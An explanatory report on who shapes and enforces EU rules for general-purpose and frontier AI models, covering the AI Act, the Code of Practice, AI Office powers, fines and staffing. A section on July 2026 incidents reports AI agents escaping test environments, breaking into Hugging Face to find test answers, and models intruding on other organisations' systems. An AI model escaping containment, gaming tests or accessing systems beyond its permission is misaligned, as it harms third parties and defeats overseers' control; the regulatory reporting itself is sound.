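# Who shapes frontier AI safety policy in Europe: institutions, regulators, civil society and companies

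## What rules apply to general-purpose AI in Europe, and who makes them?

General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. The main EU law on them is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places duties on every company that develops a GPAI model and places it on the EU market, and further duties on those with the most capable models. The Act calls these companies "providers"; "developers" means the same thing. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them.

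People in the field call the most capable current models "frontier models". The term has no legal meaning in the EU, but nearly all frontier models fall under the Act's definition of GPAI models with systemic risk.

### The institutions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts nearly all EU laws and is the only body that enforces the rules for GPAI models. Voters in all 27 member states directly elect the members of the European Parliament. Ministers from the national governments vote on laws in the Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council". The governments take turns chairing it for six months each. The European Council is a separate body in which heads of state or government set the EU's political direction, but they pass no laws.

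A regulation binds companies directly in every member state, without a national law to implement it. The Commission proposes a text, Parliament and the Council each decide on their amendments, and negotiators for the three institutions reconcile the versions in meetings called trilogues. The regulation passes only when Parliament and the Council both adopt the same text.

The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act this summer, passed unusually fast because lawmakers wanted to postpone rules that would otherwise have applied from 2 August. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026. On 16 June, Parliament adopted a position with the same wording as the final law, because it had already reached a deal with the Council (European Parliament, 2026). The Council approved the law on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July,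 published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case.

In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty as its legal basis. That article gives the EU power over its internal market, which helps explain why so much in the AI Act depends on whether a company has placed a model "on the market".

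Parliament and the Council can also let the Commission change non-essential parts of a law, such as a numerical threshold, through a "delegated act", without a new regulation. The AI Act's computing threshold, described below, has become a test of how readily the Commission will use this power.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no separate rules for GPAI models. It regulated AI systems according to the harm their use could do, so a system that screens job applicants faced strict rules and a spam filter did not. Most of the Act keeps that structure. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, down to uses with little or no risk. A GPAI model has no obvious place on that scale because thousands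 of companies can build it into products with different uses.

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces how the gap was closed. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit where Uuk works, and other groups pointed it out in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, the Slovenian government, then chairing the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. The French government pushed for this when it took the chair in 2022, and late that year the member states agreed a common position that put some obligations on providers of general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023, with tiered rules for what it called foundation models. The trilogue that ended in December 2023 merged the two positions into the current system of basic duties for all providers, lighter ones for open-source models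 and stricter ones for models with systemic risk.

Uuk argues that lawmakers already knew about the problem when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and that the launch only made it impossible to ignore. This is an interested party's account, since the Future of Life Institute had campaigned for the change. The dates support only part of it. The Council was discussing general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT came out, but the tiers, which matter most to a frontier developer, came afterwards.

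### Which models and companies the rules cover

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies cannot easily check a model against this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication) and it can generate text, speech, or text-prompted images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess does not count, even at 10^24 FLOP, because its abilities are too narrow. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

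The rules apply to providers that offer a model in the EU, including through an online interface or as a free download, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that a company uses only in-house also counts as placed on the market if it is used for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

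### Two tiers of duties

Four duties apply to every provider under Article 53. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
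- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) publicly available, are exempt from the two documentation duties but not from the duties on copyright and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

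Article 55 adds a second tier of obligations for providers of those models. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks to find its weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse. The Act defines systemic risk, in essence, as large-scale harm that stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. The Commission's list of these risks, as reported in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside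 human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

These duties begin before a model reaches the market. In the European Commission's reading, a model's life begins with the main training run, and the provider must continuously assess and reduce its risks from then on. Later versions that the same provider develops from that run count as the same model.

### The 10^25 threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a GPAI model can enter the systemic-risk class. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high impact capabilities unless its provider can show otherwise.

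For an ordinary large language model, the guidelines give a simple estimate of the training compute *C*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). The formula includes a 6 because each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects it.

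A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, to train, which is below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters and the same text, the estimate doubles to 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption applies. The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, so the true figure for the larger model could be from about 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25. The provider would have to notify even though the lower end of that range is under the threshold. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* quotes an Austrian regulator's estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which is above the threshold even with a 30% margin of error.

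Providers must include in the total the computing power they use to generate private synthetic training data, even data they throw away. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which they distil a smaller one. A small model can therefore get much of its ability from a very large training run that isn't included in its total.

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will. Because developers plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts, so the AI Office can learn of a frontier model months before the public does. The provider may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the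 Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous model poses systemic risk even if it is well protected.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold as having systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises it. Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria, including the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

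Few people defend the threshold as a good measure of danger. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* makes the common objection that an efficient model below the threshold can have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Designating individual models can address this. The opposite problem is that, as training runs grow, a fixed threshold comes to cover models well behind the frontier. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and governments had urged one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at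 10^25.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but gives little detail on how. That detail is in the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Providers that sign and follow the code can use it to show that they meet their duties, while those that do not sign have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

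The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter is largely a standard form on which providers document their models. The Copyright chapter sets out practical steps for the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. Both are for all GPAI providers, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few with systemic-risk models.

A frontier developer that signs this last chapter must first write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it will identify, judge and reduce systemic risks across its models. For each model, it then gives the AI Office a model report, which applies the framework to that model and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must normally assess the model too, in addition to the developer's own tests. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, covered independent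 external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The chapter also sets out how to report serious incidents.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Commitment 8 of the chapter requires a developer to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work on it, and giving assurance that the work is sound. The framework must describe who holds these responsibilities, and the holders must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published this legal analysis of a single commitment more than fifteen months after the Code, which suggests that the text leaves considerable room for interpretation.

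The Code may also be temporary. Under Article 53, providers can rely on it until a harmonised European standard exists. A standard would give them a legal presumption that they comply, which is stronger than what the Code offers.

### The timetable

The duties for GPAI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, if signatories had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office treated them as acting in good faith. The AI Omnibus then postponed the rules for high-risk uses, but the law firm Cooley confirms that it did not change the dates for GPAI models.

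| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for GPAI providers begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

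## What can the AI Office do to a developer, and what has it done so far?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of GPAI models, test the models itself, order a company to fix a model or take it off the EU market, and impose fines. In the first four months it publicly used only the power to demand information.

The Commission legally holds the powers and has assigned the AI Office to use them. People in the field use the two names almost interchangeably, but only the Commission can decide to fine a developer.

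The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks and may turn to its formal powers where these are not enough. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers since 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Before August, it had no formal powers to use when a company did not cooperate fully. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including the summary of training content that the Act requires.

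### Requests for information

A formal case normally starts with Article 91, which lets the AI Office require a developer to produce the documentation the Act obliges it to keep and any other information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq.

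EU regulators often distinguish between a "simple" request and a request "by decision". The AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), spelled out the difference for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, by adding Article 75a to the AI Act. A company does not have to answer a simple request, but if it does, it risks a fine for giving incorrect or misleading information. It must answer a request by decision, and it then also risks a fine for an incomplete reply and a daily penalty until it complies. It can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

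The rules for models are stricter. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91, and the article makes no exception for simple requests. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information", but that they were not as simple as the title suggests. A developer that treated such a letter as optional would risk a fine.

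### Testing the model

If the answers are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel issues a qualified alert, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", in which the developer explains its internal tests and safeguards (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

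The Act mentions access through an application programming interface (API, the connection through which other software uses a model) and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Under this regulation, the Commission can demand:

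- the model's weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with the model;
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

Evaluators can find much more with a model's weights than through an ordinary API. They can use the API to see how the model responds with its safeguards in place. If they have the weights, they can also retrain the model to look for dangerous abilities that the safeguards hide.

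A developer could obstruct a test without refusing it, for example by giving evaluators a slow connection. The Commission can therefore set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. It can also make the developer stop logging the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot see which tests they ran.

Outside experts must be independent of AI companies. The Commission looks at shared ownership, management and staff, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission can end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The AI Office may not have enough skilled people to use such access.

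### Orders, commitments and emergency measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk. In the most serious cases it can require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to end use by existing customers. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do both by cutting off access. Once people have downloaded the weights of an open model, the developer has no practical way to get them back.

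The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments. Before requiring measures, the AI Office may open another structured dialogue. If the developer then proposes steps that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law. This saves both sides years of litigation. However, vague promises would settle little, and other developers would notice. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or if the Commission relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

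The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

This may be the most threatening power for a frontier developer, which could lose customers to a blocked launch long before a court heard the case. The power may also be open to challenge. It appears in a regulation that the Commission adopted under Articles 92 and 101, and Article 101 authorises the Commission to lay down "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine. A developer could argue that a temporary ban is neither an arrangement nor a safeguard of this kind.

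### Fines

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the Act's rules for GPAI models;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or answers incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly;
- fails to carry out a measure required under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The same ceiling applies to all four:

maximum fine = 3% of *T*, or €15 million, whichever is higher

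Here *T* is the company's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the fixed sum sets the ceiling only for companies with a lower turnover. Christoph calculates that the ceiling for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. At the 3% rate, that corresponds to a turnover of just over €300 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million would face a ceiling of €15 million, three-quarters of its turnover, although any fine must be proportionate.

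Christoph also gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that withhold information or deny access to a model. Article 101 has no such lower ceiling. The figures match Article 99(5), which Mondaq cites for misleading information about AI systems. For Alphabet, the mistake would put the maximum fine at about €3 billion instead of about €9 billion.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must also take into account the developer's commitments under the Code of Practice. Before it decides, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the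 authorities' internal documents, but may not share it with the developer.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The regulation sets no other deadline for finishing a case. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

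### The developer's own products

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the product built on it. ChatGPT, for instance, is an AI system, and the OpenAI models that run it are GPAI models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but since the AI Omnibus, Article 75 has made the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two kinds. These are systems developed by the same company as the underlying model, or by another company in its corporate group, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

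OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for both its models and ChatGPT. If an unrelated company builds a tutoring app on the same model, a national authority supervises the app. National authorities also still supervise some of a developer's own systems: those in regulated products such as medical devices, those used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and some of those that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

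A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of an infringement can ask the Office to investigate. The Office then has four months to say whether it will act. It can also make a company that has broken the rules pay the full cost of the investigation, including staff costs.

Its powers over these systems differ from its powers over models:

| | GPAI models (Articles 91–93 and 101) | The developer's own AI systems (Articles 75a–75c) |
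|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a simple request for information | Article 101 allows a fine | No penalty |
| Inspecting offices | No such power | Yes, for premises in the EU |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches, 1% or €7.5 million for misleading information |
| Daily penalties | Article 101 mentions them but gives no amount or conditions | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
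| Detailed procedure | In force since 10 August 2026 | Still a draft in November 2026 |

The inspections are the biggest addition. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if a company resists. They can do this only inside the EU, while most frontier developers do their main research elsewhere. However, the AI Office may use what it finds for any purpose under the AI Act, so an inspection that begins with a chatbot could produce evidence about the model behind it.

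The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft procedure for AI systems but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

### Who can report a developer

The AI Office opened three reporting channels when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains who can use each one.

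Anyone can use the complaint tool to report a suspected infringement involving an AI system that the AI Office supervises. Complainants can use any official EU language but must identify themselves. The AI Office treats complaints confidentially and can pass them to a national authority.

The whistleblower tool is for people who work with a developer, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report problems with both models and systems, and can remain anonymous even when answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

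Companies that build products on someone else's model, called "downstream providers", have the right under Article 89(2) to complain that the model's developer has broken its duties, for example by withholding technical documentation or neglecting systemic risks. They must sign the complaint and give reasons. If the complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them.

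The complaint tool does not cover GPAI developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Members of the public and campaign groups therefore have no formal way to complain that a frontier model is unsafe, unless the problem also concerns a product such as a chatbot. To learn about problems with the models themselves, the AI Office must rely largely on insiders, business customers and the developers' own reports.

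### The first requests, August 2026

*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security. The Office sent its first requests three weeks after it gained its powers.

Sources disagree on the exact date of the requests. Mätzler gives Monday 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mondaq's date must be wrong, because a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that the requests had gone out, as Borak reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported that the Commission had first used its powers that week. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that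 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, published that weekend. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions the post.

The Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies in total, on two subjects. Virkkunen later said that about 10 developers of the most advanced models had been asked about safety, and about 20 companies about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, but that figure seems to be the total for both subjects.

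In the safety requests, the AI Office asked how developers protect their models, how they use independent outside evaluators, and how they monitor models already on the market. It enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. Virkkunen said the models had become so advanced that evaluating them took great expertise and enough time.

The AI Office sent the copyright requests to companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked them for the summary and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. This followed the order the Commission had announced, with informal dialogue before formal requests.

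The Commission did not name the recipients at first. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it had sent only simple requests for information and was continuing its dialogue with all the companies, TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports. Virkkunen later confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, according to TVN24.

### The July incidents and the November questions

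Two sets of incidents made these requests urgent. In mid-July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to their test, according to Help Net Security. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

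Officials said the next day that both companies had told the Commission before the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials were still considering whether to follow up formally.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

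This is a more serious weakness than a late report, because the Act's incident rules depend on the developer noticing that something has gone wrong. The August questions about monitoring address this problem, but only for models already on the market.

Several news outlets described these steps as an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), for example, reported in October that the EU was "investigating" both companies. But the Commission had not announced formal proceedings of the kind that can lead to a fine, and in November Virkkunen still described opening an investigation as a possible later step.

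In May, Christoph argued that early requests would show developers that the AI Office meant to supervise them routinely, and that relying too much on informal talks would strain its credibility. The AI Office started well by that standard, but then moved more slowly. It sent its detailed questions about the July incidents more than three months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and in November it was still analysing the replies to its August requests. Virkkunen says the first step is always a request for information. There is a good legal reason for this, since the Commission needs evidence to defend a fine in court, but it does not explain why the Commission waited until November to ask how many incidents there had been.

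Her public remarks have been tougher than the procedure so far. She has warned that competition may push companies to release products they have not tested enough. She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

### Does the Act apply to a model that is still in testing?

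The July incidents happened during tests, and the Commission may have no power over tests. Some legal experts argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

The Act's text gives them a good deal of support. Article 2(1)(a), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

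According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. The official added that the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

This theory would cover the July break-in, but it is hard to find in the text of the Act. Under Article 3, making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The Commission could argue that an escaped agent amounts to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory.

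The official's answer is also narrower than the Commission's 2025 guidelines, under which the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks starts with the main training run. The Code of Practice, which both companies have signed, takes the same approach. The Act itself imposes at least one duty before release, which is to notify the Commission that a model will cross the computing threshold.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if the developer later releases the model in the EU. The Commission can then say that the tests were part of the life of a model the Act covers, and ask how the developer controlled the risks. The same applies to a test version from the same training run as a model already on sale, and to an in-house model that counts as being on the market because of how the developer uses it.

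The experts who doubt that the Act applies have the stronger argument in the remaining case, where a developer tests a model, loses control of it, and never releases it or uses it for anything else. This gap is awkward because a company might decide not to release a model precisely because it proved dangerous in testing.

Timing also complicates any fine over the July incidents. The duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The five-year limit in the implementing regulation does not settle whether the Commission can fine a developer for conduct from before it had that power. A developer could contest a fine on this point as well as on the reach of the Act, and only the Court of Justice could give a final answer.

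## Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

The AI Office can check only part of what developers tell it. It depends on technical documentation, model reports and incident reports that the developers write themselves. It can now test some of their claims about what a model can do, partly with help from outside experts, but it is much less able to check what they say about events inside their laboratories.

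*Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) asks how the AI Office can know that a developer's report is correct and that the model works as described. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that adding documents to a process the developer controls does not necessarily provide independent verification.

Claims about what a model can do are much easier to check than claims about what happened inside a company. If a developer reports that its model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon, evaluators with access to the model can run their own tests and compare the results. If it reports that its agents escaped from a test environment only once, the AI Office needs the company's internal logs to check. The Office can demand those logs, but the developer decides what to log, and the Office has no power to inspect premises in a case about a model. The November questions to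 OpenAI and Anthropic were about the second kind of claim.

### Six units and about 145 people

The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units and two advisers. The AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit matter most to a frontier developer. The other four promote research and the use of AI:

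- Excellence in AI and Robotics;
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination;
- AI for Societal Good;
- AI in Health and Life Science.

One adviser covers science and the other international affairs.

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary, mainly because they come from different dates. The best current figures come from a Commission official quoted in Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). At the end of July the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance. The Office's own page gives "more than 125", which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* also reported around September 2025. That figure is probably out of date, although the page has been updated to mention a political agreement of May 2026.

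Two other counts of the AI Safety unit differ slightly, though not enough to matter much. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives 36, two days before Soares. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. People may have left after June, or the counts may treat temporary staff differently.

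The number of those 145 people who work on enforcement matters more. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 did, roughly the size of one of the two units. The two units together have 72 people, half the Office. The number working only on frontier models is probably lower, since the legal unit also handles the rest of the AI Act.

The Office started small and has grown quickly. In a December 2024 article on the European Business Review site, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that it had about 85 staff, some 30 of them working on the AI Act.

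### The posts for 2027

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement, coincidentally the current size of the AI Safety unit. Soares reported on 30 July that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, which Parliament and the Council have to agree on. Fortune's (2026) report the next day that the EU "is now expanding" the Office by 38 people was therefore premature. In early December, it was still unclear whether the budget would pay for all the posts.

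In July, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 contract jobs over the course of 2027, presumably the same posts, in the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit. The plan was tentative, as the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. It was looking for people who could test models, investigate infringements and assess the security of model weights, as well as lawyers, paralegals and staff to keep track of correspondence with developers.

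Contracts run for one year at first and six years at most, so the AI Office would lose experienced contract staff unless it found them another kind of post. Even with full funding, many of the new staff would arrive more than a year after enforcement began.

In November 2025 the Office had a larger plan, for 53 extra staff, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. That number also covered a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision, so the two plans may not be directly comparable.

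Pay is only one obstacle to hiring technical staff. Transformer reports that the AI Office has advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax, while technical staff at the top AI companies can earn millions. Recruitment takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people left in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute, which has more freedom over pay and can hire most nationalities for technical jobs.

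Voss wanted the AI Office to have at least 200 people in its compliance and safety units alone. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising GPAI models by 2030, because the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. He does not explain how Pour Demain arrived at 160, so the number is hard to assess. It is still a demanding target, because even if all 38 new posts went to the two main units, they would have 110 people, and the Office would need 50 more within about three years.

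The AI Safety unit also has few staff for the range of risks it covers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that METR, a leading non-profit evaluator of AI models, employed 30 people and worked almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The EU unit has only slightly more staff to cover agents, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the other systemic risks on the Commission's list.

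### Contractors and scientific advisers

The AI Office can borrow some of the expertise it lacks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, helps run the secretariat of the Scientific Panel. It also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which began by studying large online platforms' algorithms for another EU law, the Digital Services Act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports DG CONNECT on cyber questions.

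For frontier models in particular, the Office has turned to contractors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million, in six lots. Five cover specific risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats;
- cyber offence;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation;
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

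The sixth lot appears to cover AI agents, since a European Commission FAQ mentions one on testing their safety and security.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announced in February that the CBRN contract had gone to a group led by FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI. Three subcontractors add expertise in modelling threats, CBRN weapons and building tests. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it will try to make models misbehave.

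The CBRN group will begin its three years of work by holding workshops with the AI Office to work out how someone might misuse a model and how much help from the model would be too much. It will then build tests for those scenarios, run them on frontier models and brief the Commission on new developments. This gives the Office evidence that does not come from developers.

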